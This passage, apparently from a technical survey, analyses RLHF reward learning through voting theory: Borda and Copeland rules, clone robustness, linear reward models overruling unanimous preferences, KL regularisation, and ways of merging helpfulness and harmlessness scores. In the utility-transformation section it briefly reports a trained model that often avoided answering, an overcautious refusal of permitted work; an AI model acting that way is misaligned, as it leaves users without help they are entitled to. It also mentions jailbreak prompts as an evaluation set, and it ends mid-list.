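The proof above uses Zermelo's equation, which sets predicted wins equal to actual wins. According to Halpern and colleagues, the early authors assumed that the results came from a Bradley–Terry model, and Lowell Bruce Anderson and colleagues stated the link to Borda voting in nearly its present form in 2009.

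Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, applied the result to RLHF. They studied hidden context, meaning anything that affects a label but is not an input to the reward model. Examples include the annotator's identity, the criterion the annotator applied, facts only the annotator could see, and lapses of judgement. Their proof covers all of these because it uses only the overall frequency with which one output beats another.

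They illustrate the problem with a college-admissions chatbot. Most of its users come from high-income families and prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Training on their feedback makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which helps the majority slightly but greatly hurts the students who need the grant.

Siththaranjan and colleagues explain this by rewriting the Borda score as the average, over annotators, of the share of outputs that each annotator places below the one in question. Training therefore averages people's percentile ranks, and a percentile can't exceed 100 no matter how much someone stands to gain. They also found that the Borda ranking matches the ranking by average utility if the disagreement amounts to random noise that is independent and has the same distribution for every output.

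Their synthetic experiment tests the theory. Each output is a number between 0 and 1. Below 0.8, an output is worth its own number. At 0.8 and above, a hidden coin toss makes it worth either twice its number or nothing. The average value therefore rises steadily over the range, but the Borda score drops from 0.9 to 0.45 at 0.8. The learned rewards closely followed the Borda score.

They also trained reward models based on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 language model, using a dataset from Anthropic in which some labels marked the more helpful answer and others the more harmless one. They tested whether each reward model scored a safe answer or a harmful one higher on jailbreak prompts, which people write to trick a model into misbehaving.

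| Training labels | Preferred the harmful answer | Picked the more helpful answer on ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, one score per answer | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, pessimistic score | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The pessimistic score comes from a reward model that predicts a distribution of scores for each answer. The researchers ranked answers by the 1st percentile of that distribution, which penalises answers on which the two kinds of label conflict. Ranking by the distribution's average did worse than ordinary training, with a rate of 32.1%, so the improvement came from the pessimism.

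The experiment is now mainly of historical interest, and the researchers had to create part of the conflict themselves. In the original data, the prompt usually revealed the criterion, because the harmlessness labels came with prompts meant to provoke harm, so a reward model could learn to apply the right criterion to each prompt. The team therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite criterion. GPT-3.5 agreed with the human annotators 63% of the time when it applied the same criterion they had. The rate of 25.1% is also weak evidence for the Borda rule specifically, since many ways of merging the two sets of labels would give a rate between 3.7% and 52.4%.

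### Near-duplicate answers

Language models often produce the same answer in many wordings. In the care-home example, with one copy of each answer, C makes up a third of the sample and B ranks first. Adding three paraphrases of A reduces C's share to a sixth and moves A ahead of B, although the paraphrases add no information about what people want.

Voting theorists call this a failure of independence of clones, a condition that Nicolaus Tideman introduced in 1987. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, adapted it to outputs that are similar but not identical. Their version requires a distance between outputs, for example between the numerical vectors (embeddings) that a language model assigns to texts. A training method is robust to approximate clones if, for every set of outputs and every tolerance $\delta > 0$, there is a distance $\varepsilon > 0$ such that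 adding a new output $y'$ within $\varepsilon$ of an existing output $y$ has two effects:

- $y$ and $y'$ receive rewards within $\delta$ of each other;
- the reward of every output that was already in the set changes by at most $\delta$.

The definition assumes that the labels match the population's true preference frequencies both before and after the addition, so it concerns the aggregation rule and not sampling noise. Standard training does not meet the definition, because even a near-identical paraphrase of A counts as a full extra rival for every other answer. The paraphrase's effect therefore does not shrink to zero as its wording approaches A's.

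Procaccia and colleagues' remedy is to weight each output by how much of the space of possible outputs it represents. If $w(y)$ is the share of that space lying closer to $y$ than to any other sampled output, the new loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_w(r) = -\sum_{y,z} w(y)\,w(z)\,P(y \succ z)\,\log\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_y w(y)\,r(y)^2.$$

In an illustration by Procaccia and colleagues, three outputs sit at the corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1) of a unit square and have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-copy of the third output at (0.9, 1) reduces the original's weight to 0.025 and gives the copy 0.395, while the other two weights fall only slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24. The original and its copy together have a weight of 0.42, close to the 0.375 the original had alone. Procaccia and colleagues proved that the weighted loss is robust to approximate clones if each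 annotator's reward changes only gradually with distance.

The proof from the start of this section still applies, with $w$ in place of $D$. The weighted method is also a Borda rule, but it averages over the space of outputs instead of over the outputs the model sampled. If the developer deletes C from the care-home example, C's region of that space is assigned to the neighbouring outputs, and A still overtakes B.

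The winner also depends on the distance measure used to compare answers. If an embedding spaces the three answers evenly, each has a weight of one third and B wins. Another embedding might respond mostly to whether an answer makes a recommendation, which would place B and C closer together. If the weights are then 0.5 for A, 0.35 for B and 0.15 for C, C's weight is below the one-fifth threshold and A wins. Halpern and colleagues point out more generally that the guarantee holds only relative to a chosen geometry, so the developer no longer has to find duplicates but has to specify when answers count as close.

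Procaccia and colleagues tested both losses on descriptions of Paris. GPT-4o mini wrote the descriptions and played three types of annotator, who differed in how much they cared about food, art and romance. With the standard loss, descriptions about romance had the highest average reward until the researchers added near-duplicates, after which those about art did. With the weighted loss, the averages hardly changed. The test is artificial, and the researchers say it does not show how common the problem is in practice. Their theorem assumes many comparisons of every pair of outputs, but an output in a real dataset may appear in only one comparison. They suggest grouping similar outputs and treating each group as a single option.

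### Taking the majority label first

Many developers keep only the majority's label for each pair. In the proof, $P(y \succ z)$ then becomes 1 if most annotators prefer $y$ and 0 if most prefer $z$. With even sampling, an output's average win rate becomes the share of its rivals that it beats by majority vote, which is the score that Copeland's rule ranks by.

In the care-home example, A now beats two rivals, B beats one and C beats none. A comes first, and it stays first if the developer removes C or adds paraphrases of any answer, because a Condorcet winner keeps winning its contests against the others. Duplicates can still change the winner under Copeland's rule when majorities form a cycle. Suppose most people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, so that each answer wins once. If the developer adds an exact copy of A, C beats the copy too and takes first place with two wins.

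The price is that a majority of 51% counts as much as one of 99%.

### When standard training follows majorities

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, try to explain why RLHF works well in practice even though the Borda count can reject a Condorcet winner. They assume that exactly one person labels each pair of outputs, because a second label would double the cost. Every $P(y \succ z)$ in the dataset is then 0 or 1, so the Borda count and Copeland's rule give the same ranking. They show that, under this assumption, training ranks a Condorcet winner first whenever the dataset contains one, and reproduces the whole majority ranking whenever the majorities form no cycle.

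The proof has a gap that is easy to repair. It sets the gradient of the unpenalised loss to zero, but no finite rewards make it zero when one output wins every comparison, as a Condorcet winner does here. The proof works if the loss includes the squared penalty.

A more serious limitation is that each "majority" in this theorem consists of one person. Suppose that a different randomly drawn annotator labels each of the three pairs in the care-home example. B wins both of its comparisons with probability 0.40, and A wins both of its comparisons with probability 0.36. With probability 0.24 the labels form a cycle, which gives all three answers the same reward. B is therefore more likely than A to come first, even though A is the population's Condorcet winner. If the reward model learns from many similar prompts, these single labels should average out to the population's frequencies, and the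 result would again be close to the Borda count.

Having one person label all the pairs for a prompt does not produce a real majority either. Xiao and colleagues cite OpenAI's practice of having labelers rank four to nine responses. If the labeler gives a consistent ranking, the majority ranking for that prompt is that person's ranking.

Xiao and colleagues call the agreement with majorities "largely incidental", and they recommend taking the majority label whenever several people judge each pair. They prove that this method respects unanimous preferences, ranks an output first whenever more than half of the annotators do, and follows pairwise majorities when they are consistent. These guarantees require each annotator to rank all the outputs, which takes far more labelling. Halpern and colleagues observe that RLHF has worked well on tasks where annotators largely agree, and in those cases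 most voting rules pick the same answer. This may be a simpler explanation for RLHF's success.

Xiao and colleagues also consider what distribution of answers a model should produce. They treat the reward as a recipe for one, in which each output's probability is proportional to $e^{r(y)}$, and they propose three criteria:

- **Preference matching.** If some distribution $p$ satisfies $p(y)/(p(y)+p(z)) = P(y \succ z)$ for every pair, the method must return it. With two answers and a 60–40 split, the model should give the more popular answer 60% of the time. Such a distribution exists exactly when the pooled preferences fit a Bradley–Terry model.
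- **Preference equivalence.** If swapping two outputs in everyone's rankings leaves the overall pattern of rankings unchanged apart from the names, the two must have equal probability. In a symmetric three-way cycle, each output should appear a third of the time.
- **Group preference matching.** The developer divides the annotators into groups whose preferences each fit a Bradley–Terry model, finds the matching distribution for each group, and averages these distributions by group size.

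Standard training satisfies preference matching and preference equivalence but not group preference matching. In the care-home example, the 60% who favour A and the 40% who favour B each want their favourite answer every time. Group preference matching therefore requires A in 60% of answers and B in 40%, as random dictatorship would give. The fitted reward instead leads to A in 38% of answers, B in 51%, and C, the careless answer that nobody prefers to B, in 11%.

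The target of group preference matching can depend on how people are grouped, although Xiao and colleagues state that it is always unique. Suppose that one person ranks three outputs x, y, z and another ranks them z, y, x. Treating each person as a group gives x and z half the probability each and y none. But the two people together are evenly split on every pair, which fits a Bradley–Terry model with equal rewards, so treating them as one group gives each output a third. Preference matching also requires a third each, and standard training returns that distribution. Whether standard training fails group preference matching therefore depends on how the developer draws the groups.

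The trained model may violate a criterion that standard training satisfies, because the criteria apply to probabilities proportional to $e^{r(y)}$, whereas the KL-penalised policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$. The two are the same only if the reference policy gives all outputs equal probability and $\beta$ is 1. If the reference policy gives two answers equal probability and $\beta$ is 0.5, a 60–40 split between them becomes 69–31.

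## Can a reward model overrule a unanimous preference?

A real reward model can overrule a unanimous preference, even though the Borda ranking respects unanimity. The model computes all its scores from shared parameters, and the parameters that best fit the dataset as a whole may get a unanimous comparison wrong.

### One set of weights for all answers

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, study a simple model with this property, which they call linear social choice. A feature vector $x_y$ lists numerical properties of output $y$, and the reward is a weighted sum of them:

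$$r(y) = \theta \cdot x_y = \sum_j \theta_j\, x_{y,j}.$$

In a language model, the features would be the numbers the network computes just before its final layer, and $\theta$ would be the weights of that layer. Each annotator also ranks outputs by a weighted sum of the same features, but with their own weights.

Suppose two features describe the answers to the care-home prompt: how much guidance an answer gives, and how open it leaves the decision. The larger group (60%) ranks answers by guidance alone, and the smaller group (40%) by openness alone. Answer C is now a good compromise, and D is a slightly worse version of it.

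| Answer | Guidance | Openness | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: recommends the move | 10 | 0 | 0.381 |
| B: considerations only | 0 | 10 | −0.185 |
| C: considerations and a tentative recommendation | 9 | 9 | 0.176 |
| D: a weaker version of C | 8.8 | 8 | 0.187 |

Everyone prefers C to D, because C is better on both features. Yet when everyone labels all six pairs, minimising the Bradley–Terry loss gives D the higher reward. The fitted weights are 0.0381 for guidance and −0.0185 for openness, so the model penalises openness, the only feature the smaller group wants. Fitting a separate score for each answer to the same labels would have put C first and D last.

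The negative weight arises because labels record which answer wins but not by how much. A gives one point more guidance than C and ten points more than B, but it wins 60% of the labels in both cases. A model that rewarded guidance alone would have to predict a much narrower win over C than over B. A is also nine points less open than C, so counting openness slightly against an answer brings the prediction for that pair closer to 60%. In all five disputed comparisons, the answer that the smaller group dislikes wins, and the fitted model counts that dislike in the answer's favor. As a result, the model predicts one of the six pairs badly, giving C a 49.7% chance of beating D when C wins 100% of those comparisons.

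With $\beta = 0.5$, the tiny reward gap between C and D would make D only 2% more common than C. But the same weights also apply to answers nobody has labelled. A new answer with 8.9 points of guidance and 1 of openness is worse than C for everyone, yet it gets a higher reward, 0.32. If the reference policy gave both answers equally often, the trained model would give the worse one about a third more often than C.

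### How general the failure is

Ge and colleagues consider every method that chooses the weights by minimising a loss of the form

$$L(\theta) = \sum_{a \ne b} n_{a \succ b}\;\ell\big(r(b) - r(a)\big),$$

where $n_{a \succ b}$ is the number of annotators who prefer $a$ to $b$, and $\ell$ is the penalty for scoring $b$ above $a$ by a given amount. The Bradley–Terry loss is $\ell(t) = \log(1+e^t)$. They prove that the method can contradict a unanimous preference if $\ell$ takes some value below $\ell(0)$ and is either convex and nondecreasing or strictly convex. This covers most losses that a developer might use, including the exponential and hinge losses. It holds even though every annotator ranks every output, so more labels would not help.

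Their proof starts with three outputs whose feature values are (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0). A majority ranks them in that order, and the minority ranks them in reverse. With the Bradley–Terry loss, the best fit spaces the three rewards evenly, which requires a positive weight on the first feature and none on the second. The proof then adds a near-copy of each output. The copy of the third output has slightly less of the first feature and very slightly more of the second. The minority prefers this copy because it dislikes the first feature, and the majority prefers it because it cares a great deal about the second. The added outputs barely change the fitted weights, so the copy gets a lower reward than the original even though everyone prefers it. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026) mention an error in the published proof in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*. The proof gives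 the majority weights of (1, 1), which would make the majority prefer the original. Giving the second feature a large enough weight repairs the argument.

The same theorem shows that these methods fail pairwise majority consistency. If a ranking agrees with the majority on every pair and some set of weights produces it, this axiom requires the method to return that ranking. In the care-home example, the majority ranking is A, C, D, B, and rewarding guidance alone produces it, but the fitted reward ranks D above C.

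Keeping only the majority's label for each pair restores majority consistency but does not ensure respect for unanimous preferences. Ge and colleagues prove that no linear rule can guarantee such respect if it uses only which side won each pair. Sometimes no set of weights reproduces the majority ranking, so the rule has to reverse at least one majority preference. Because it treats a 51% majority the same as a 100% one, it may reverse a unanimous preference. Xiao and colleagues' guarantees for majority labels avoid this problem only because they assume unrestricted rewards.

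### A Copeland rule that respects unanimity

Ge and colleagues' remedy, leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality, treats unanimous pairs as fixed and fills the ranking from the top:

1. Compute each output's Copeland score.
2. List the pairs on which everyone agrees, and from then on consider only weights that rank all of those pairs correctly.
3. Take the output with the highest Copeland score and check whether any such weights rank it first. If none do, try the output with the next highest score, and so on.
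4. Fix the first place and repeat the check for second place, then for third, until the ranking is complete.

Each check is a linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints that computers solve quickly. For $m$ outputs, the method may need a number of checks proportional to $m^2$. The last check also produces weights that can score new outputs.

The rule respects unanimity and satisfies pairwise majority consistency. It also ranks an output first whenever more than half of the annotators do, and the winner stays first if an annotator moves it up in their ranking. By contrast, Kemeny's rule, which picks the ranking that disagrees with the annotators on the fewest pairs, can violate unanimity when restricted to rankings that some set of weights can produce.

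The rule requires the majority's choice on every pair and a list of the unanimous pairs, but a typical dataset has a few comparisons per person. Ge and colleagues suggest estimating both from samples, or first fitting weights to each annotator and using those to fill in the missing comparisons. The rule also requires that a weighted sum of the features describe each annotator's preferences. Otherwise, there may be no weights that match all the unanimous preferences, in which case the rule returns nothing.

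The rule also has a fairness problem. On the care-home prompt, it returns A, C, D, B, which is the larger group's ranking. The smaller group has no influence at 40% of the population, and would still have none at 49%. Any method that satisfies pairwise majority consistency gives the same result here, which is a reason to want a method that respects unanimous preferences without satisfying that condition.

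### Keeping the loss and changing the data

Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, ask whether ordinary training can respect unanimity without a special voting procedure. They explain that it can fail because a large reward difference in either direction increases the loss on pairs that annotators disagree about, so the weights cannot simply grow until every comparison comes out right. Within this limit, training fits the comparisons that reduce the loss most, which tend to be common ones and those between outputs whose features are far apart. In the care-home example, C and D lie 1.02 apart in feature space, while the disputed pairs lie between 8 and 14 apart.

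Unanimity can still fail with more flexible reward functions if their size is fixed in advance. Hollender and Kraiczy prove this for polynomial rewards of any fixed degree $k$, using three annotators and $k(k+1)+2$ outputs, so eight outputs are enough for degree two. They prove a similar result for neural networks with one hidden layer of fixed width and bounded weights, and conjecture that it extends to transformers, the architecture of current language models.

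Their positive result concerns linear rewards. Suppose that the comparisons point evenly in all directions of feature space, that both outputs in every comparison are the same distance apart, and that at least two annotators have different preferences. Training then respects every unanimous preference, including preferences about outputs that no one has compared. With such data, an annotator's share of the loss depends only on the length of $\theta$ and its angle to the annotator's own weights. If $\theta$ went against some direction that everyone likes, the developer could tilt it towards that direction, without changing its length, and reduce its angle to every annotator's weights at once. Everyone's loss would fall, so the original $\theta$ was not the best fit.

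A developer can make the distances equal by dividing each difference between feature vectors by its length before computing the loss. In the care-home example, this changes the weights to 0.80 for guidance and 0.42 for openness, and the ranking becomes C, D, A, B. This ranking agrees with the unanimous preference, even though the directions are still uneven. It also places D above A, although 60% of annotators prefer A to D. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that majority consistency can fail even with perfectly even data, but they doubt that majority consistency is desirable, since it requires the outcome to switch completely when a group passes 50%.

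Neither equal distances alone nor even directions alone guarantee success. Covering all directions is hard when the representation has hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Hollender and Kraiczy suggest looking for directions that the data covers poorly, then reweighting the comparisons or collecting more, but they do not say how many comparisons this would take.

### Measuring the strain with slack

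Nasipuri and colleagues allow each output a small correction to its linear score, which they call slack:

$$r(y) = \theta\cdot x_y + \varepsilon_y.$$

The method then minimizes the total slack, $\sum_y |\varepsilon_y|$, while requiring $r(a) \ge r(b) + \eta$ for every pair on which everyone, or a majority, prefers $a$ to $b$. The developer chooses the margin $\eta$, and each weight must lie between −1 and 1. If majority preferences form a cycle, the method drops enough majority pairs to break it but keeps all the unanimous ones. A single linear program finds the answer, and unlike the Copeland rule, it always has a solution.

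The total slack is meant to measure how far the reward must depart from what the features can express to satisfy the axioms, but it depends heavily on the chosen margin $\eta$. For example, suppose three outputs $a$, $b$ and $c$ have a single feature with values 0, 1 and 2, and annotators rank them $b$, $c$, $a$. No weight on the feature produces this ranking. Nasipuri and colleagues illustrate the repair with a weight of 1 and a slack of 1.001 on $b$, which gives a margin of 0.001. But a weight of 0.0005 achieves the same margin with a slack of only 0.0015. A small total may therefore reflect a small margin rather than a good fit. Positive slack also does not prove that linear rewards violate the axioms, because the chosen margin may be larger than linear rewards can achieve.

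The corrections apply only to outputs in the dataset, so the developer can use only $\theta$ on new ones. Minimising slack may not give the best $\theta$. In one of their examples, with four outputs and one annotator, the weight with the least slack gets four of the six pairs wrong, while another gets only two wrong. A second version of the program therefore also penalises the linear part for each comparison where it misses the margin.

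The researchers tested both versions on data from the Habermas Machine, a system that writes group statements for people who disagree about political questions. Each group of five people had ranked four statements. They sampled 500 groups at a time and represented each statement by 768 features.

| Method | Unanimous pairs reversed | Other majority pairs reversed | Total slack |
|---|---|---|---|
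| Linear Bradley–Terry | 2.24% | 22.71% | – |
| Least slack | 0.65% | 1.91% | 0.0021 |
| Slack plus a charge for errors | 0.44% | 1.72% | 0.0025 |

The failure occurs on real preferences, but not often. With every weight at zero, slack alone could satisfy the constraints with a total of 0.02, so the features remove the need for about nine-tenths of that slack. The comparison favours the new methods because it counts errors on the same pairs that their programs were built to satisfy, so it does not show that they rank new statements better.

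### Do learned features or real disagreement make this moot?

Developers train the features along with the weights, which weakens the result. If the outputs lie in general position (no three on a line, no four on a plane and so on) and there are at most one more of them than there are features, then for any ranking, some set of weights produces it. A model with 768 features can therefore rank four such answers to one prompt in any order. Conflicts arise because the same weights are used for thousands of prompts. A larger network that also adjusts its features can more easily avoid these conflicts, but training won't necessarily make it fit small unanimous differences when large disputed ones affect the loss more.

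Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, analyse what better features can and cannot fix. Let $\bar p$ be the true share of annotators who prefer one output to another, and let $\tilde p$ be the average of that share over all pairs that the features cannot tell apart. The gap between a reward model's loss and the lowest loss that any predictor could reach then splits exactly into two parts:

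$$L(r)-L^* = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\bar p\,\|\,\tilde p)\big]}_{\text{embedding loss}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\tilde p\,\|\,\sigma(\Delta r))\big]}_{\text{agreement cost}},$$

where $\Delta r$ is the difference in reward. The embedding loss comes from outputs that look alike to the model, and the agreement cost comes from preferences that no single score can reproduce. Take the earlier majority cycle, in which two-thirds prefer x to y, y to z, and z to x. If the features cannot distinguish x from z, the model must score them equally. If the features distinguish all three, the cycle still prevents any score from matching all the preferences.

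Dong and colleagues present this as a tradeoff in which richer features reduce the first part and increase the second, but they prove only that lower bounds on the two parts move in opposite directions. In the three-output example, the lowest achievable total is about 0.057 per pair with or without the richer features, and only the part it is counted under changes. More generally, adding features cannot raise the lowest achievable total, because every reward available before is still available. In their experiments, which included joke ratings and sushi rankings, the total was often lowest at an intermediate number of features, so that pattern must have another cause, such as an imperfectly fitted reward. Richer features should therefore help with unanimity, which a score can always respect, but not with cycles.

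Another objection is that people rarely all agree, but how often they do depends on how many people judge each pair. The error rates in the Habermas Machine experiment imply that about a quarter of pairs were unanimous among five people. In larger groups, labeling errors make unanimity less likely. If 17 people all prefer one answer but each mislabels 5% of pairs, their labels will be unanimous only 42% of the time. A developer who wanted to protect near-unanimous preferences would need to choose a threshold, such as 95%, because the theorems do not specify one.

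Hollender and Kraiczy answer this objection by treating criteria as the voters. Developers often judge answers by a short list of principles, such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and one answer can easily be better on all of them. Guidance and openness in the care-home example can also be read as two criteria, which get 60% and 40% of the labels. The fitted reward would then give the higher score to an answer that is worse on both, which is harder to excuse than overruling a rare consensus.

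### What the reference policy changes

A trained policy can violate a unanimous preference even when the reward model respects it. Training with a KL penalty multiplies each answer's probability under the reference policy by a factor proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$, so a worse answer stays more common if it was sufficiently more likely under the reference policy. If the reference policy gives D ten times as often as C and $\beta$ is 0.5, C's reward must exceed D's by more than 1.15 before the trained model gives C more often.

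The penalty can also improve a rule's axiomatic properties. *Regularization in the Axiomatic Approach to Learning from Human Preferences* (ICML 2026) reports a proof that this kind of regularisation does so for rules based on the von Neumann winner, another name for maximal lotteries. The Borda rule still fails key axioms when regularised. The paper takes this as a reason to prefer algorithms based on the von Neumann winner to standard RLHF.

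Holliday, Lesnikowski and Maura-Rivero (2026), in *An Axiomatic Analysis of DPO and NLHF as Reference-Dependent Probabilistic Voting Rules*, show how strong the penalty has to be for one important axiom. Monotonicity requires that moving an answer up in someone's ranking never makes the model give it less often. They compare Direct Preference Optimization with Nash learning from human feedback, which trains a policy that no other policy can beat in head-to-head comparisons once both pay a KL penalty of strength $\tau$. Its solution satisfies

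$$\pi(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\big(m_y(\pi)/2\tau\big),$$

where $m_y(\pi)$ is the average margin by which annotators prefer $y$ to an answer drawn from $\pi$ itself. Moving $y$ up changes $\pi$, and the new mix of answers may contain more of those that beat $y$.

When annotators give complete rankings, Nash learning is monotone exactly when the regularization strength $\tau$ is at least 1/8. If their preferences can be incomplete or inconsistent, the threshold is 3/8. The researchers who introduced the method tried values from 0.005 to 0.02 and reported results for 0.008, about a sixteenth of the lower threshold. Direct Preference Optimization is monotone at any regularization strength.

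It fails a different test, which requires that adding a person who ranks an answer first never makes that answer less likely. Holliday and colleagues found a failure in CoVal, an OpenAI dataset in which an average of about 17 people ranked four answers to each of 1,399 prompts. With an open-weight model as the reference policy and $\beta = 0.1$, adding one such person cut the answer's probability from 87% to 27%. That reference policy put almost all its probability on a single answer. When the reference policy spread its probability evenly, they found only negligible failures. Nash learning also fails this test, at every value of $\tau$.

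Such failures were counted on prompts where one person's ranking could change an answer's probability by at least one percentage point. There were between 13 and 332 of these prompts, depending on the settings. Nash learning broke monotonicity on about 5% of them at $\tau = 0.01$ and on none at $\tau = 0.1$. Direct Preference Optimization failed the added-person test on 14–20% of them at $\beta = 0.1$.

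If a developer trains on one group's preferences and then on another's, using the first result as the new reference policy, Direct Preference Optimization in theory gives the same final policy in either order, but Nash learning may not. On at least 18–21% of all CoVal prompts, the annotators could be split into two groups for which the order changed the Nash learning result. The ICML paper's case for rules of this kind is therefore hard to extend to training in several stages. Such rules also do not ensure monotonicity with the weak penalties that developers have used.

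## How are scores for several criteria merged into one training signal?

Developers who score each answer on several criteria usually merge the scores into a weighted sum,

$$R(x,y)=\sum_i w_i\,r_i(x,y),$$

and train the model on $R$ as if it were a single reward.

Doubling all of one criterion's scores has the same effect on $R$ as doubling its weight, so a weight means little until the scores have a fixed scale. That scale is often accidental, because the gap between two answers' Bradley–Terry scores reflects how consistently labelers prefer one to the other. If labelers comparing two answers agree on which is safer 95 times in 100, but on which is more helpful only 73 times, the score gaps are about 3 and 1. With equal weights, safety then counts about three times as much as helpfulness for that pair.

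The sum also doesn't show how much each criterion contributed. Suppose a developer scores two new answers to the care-home prompt, with 0 representing an acceptable reference answer. Answer P, a confident recommendation that overlooks the father's medical condition, scores 4 for helpfulness and −2 for safety. Answer Q scores 1 on both. Both answers total 2, so training treats them as equally good. If the developer doubles the helpfulness scores, the totals become 6 for P and 3 for Q.

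### Averaging rewards multiplies policies

In the care-home example, adding the two groups' rewards amounted to multiplying their policies. The same holds for any number of criteria. Since the best policy for $r_i$ alone is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r_i/\beta}$, weights that sum to 1 give

$$\prod_i \pi_i^{\,w_i} \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}^{\,\sum_i w_i}\exp\Big(\sum_i w_i r_i/\beta\Big) = \pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{R/\beta},$$

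which is the best policy for $R$, up to normalisation.

Dütting, Mirrokni and colleagues derived this result in *Mechanism Design for Large Language Models* (2023) while designing auctions in which advertisers bid to influence a text. Each advertiser supplies a language model, and the bids set the weights. The paper compares the product with a plain weighted average of the models' probabilities, which corresponds to training one model on the advertisers' pooled example texts. The average minimises $\sum_i w_i\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_i\,\|\,\pi)$, while the product minimises $\sum_i w_i\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_i)$.

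In their demonstration, the two advertisers were an airline and a resort in Hawaii. The averaged model advertised both businesses when the airline's weight was between 0.4 and 0.75, but the multiplied model did so only at 0.45 and 0.5. They show only one text per setting, so the example illustrates the difference between the models but doesn't measure it.

The product usually gives a low score to an answer that one policy almost excludes, but this is not a veto. Another policy can offset the low probability by giving the answer a high enough one, which is why P and Q tie.

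The same identity lets a developer change the weights without retraining. *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) combines separately trained models by choosing, at each step, the token with the highest weighted product of probabilities. Multiplying probabilities token by token only approximates multiplying the probabilities of whole answers. With three equally weighted objectives for an assistant, this method achieved 12.8% more reward than averaging the models' parameters. Retraining on the weighted rewards still gave a better balance between harmlessness and humour.

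### Making a sum behave like "and"

A developer may want answers that are good on every criterion, without letting one compensate for another. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derive a reward for this aim. They call an output good on criterion $i$ if it would be preferred by that criterion to a chosen reference output. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this has probability $\sigma(r_i - r_i^{\text{ref}})$. If judgements on the different criteria are independent once the prompt and output are fixed, the probability that the output is good on all of them is the product of these terms. Because KL-penalised training multiplies an output's probability by the exponential of its reward, the right reward is the logarithm of that product:

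$$u(x,y)=\sum_i \log\sigma\big(r_i(x,y)-r_i^{\text{ref}}(x)\big).$$

Suppose output A beats the reference 90% of the time on each of two criteria, while output B does so 45% of the time on one and 99% on the other. Their raw rewards have the same sum. But A has an 81% chance of being good on both criteria and B has a 45% chance, so with $\beta=1$ the transformed reward favours A by a factor of 1.8. The transformation also gives less weight to improvements in outputs that are already good. Raising an output's win rate against the reference from 99% to 99.9% makes it about ten times as common under the raw reward, but only 1% more common under the transformed reward.

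The independence assumption matters when criteria overlap. If two criteria are near-synonyms, such as politeness and courtesy, an output with a 50% chance of being good on each has nearly a 50% chance of being good on both. The formula gives 25%, so it counts the same quality twice.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, with a small PaLM 2 model as the policy. An output counted as a win if a separate, larger reward model scored it above the starting model's median on both criteria. The transformed sum won more often than the best of nine weighted sums of the raw rewards, at every distance from the starting model. The researchers attribute the gain at short distances mainly to the "and" effect. At longer distances, the raw sum also did worse because the policy exploited errors in the reward models.

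The method requires choosing reference outputs instead of weights. A lower reference for helpfulness makes that criterion easier to satisfy and shifts training towards harmlessness. The reference also has to depend on the prompt, because Bradley–Terry rewards have no natural zero. In tests on helpfulness, applying the log-sigmoid with a constant reference of 0 did worse than using raw rewards.

### Penalising low scores

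Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, start from the Inada conditions in economics. These describe a good whose first units are extremely valuable and whose later units add less and less. Their transformation has a threshold $\tau$, below which a score is unacceptable:

$$\text{IRT}(r)=\begin{cases}\dfrac{(r-\tau+1)^{1-\gamma}-1}{1-\gamma} & \text{if } r>\tau,\\[2mm] b\,(r-\tau) & \text{if } r\le\tau.\end{cases}$$

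The parameter $\gamma$ sets how quickly further gains lose value, and $b$ sets the penalty for falling short. When $\gamma=1$, the first line becomes $\log(r-\tau+1)$. The best settings in their search were $\tau=0$, $\gamma=1$ and $b=2$, which multiply negative scores by two and compress positive ones.

The table compares the rules by applying each one to both scores of P and Q. It shows how many times the trained model produces Q for each time it produces P, if the reference policy produces them equally often and the KL penalty is 1.

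| Rule | Original scores | Helpfulness scores doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1 | 0.05 |
| Log-sigmoid | 4.6 | 5.4 |
| Inada | 44 | 36 |

Doubling the helpfulness scores has little effect under either transformation because P is already well above the reference on helpfulness. Units still matter for low scores. Doubling the safety scores instead would raise the log-sigmoid figure from 4.6 to 36.

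Maura-Rivero and colleagues trained a Gemma 2B model on helpfulness and harmlessness rewards, transforming only the harmlessness reward. A larger Gemma model then compared its answers with those of a model trained on the plain sum. It judged the first model's answers more harmless in 75% of comparisons, excluding ties, or 61% if ties count as half. For helpfulness, both figures were 52%. Removing the extra penalty for low harmlessness scores made the model much less helpful because it often avoided answering. This is hard to explain, since a weaker penalty for harm should reduce evasion. One could also object to using a single threshold of 0 for all prompts, since the rewards have no natural zero.

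### A comparison of seven rules

Williams (2024), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback*, compared seven ways of combining scores and found no measurable difference between them. GPT-3.5 Turbo compared pairs of answers on about a dozen principles, including factuality, toxicity and conciseness, and Williams trained a separate preference model for each. The rules were:

- a weighted sum;
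- the minimum;
- a softened minimum;
- a lower quantile;
- the median;
- the geometric mean, which is Nash welfare with criteria in place of people;
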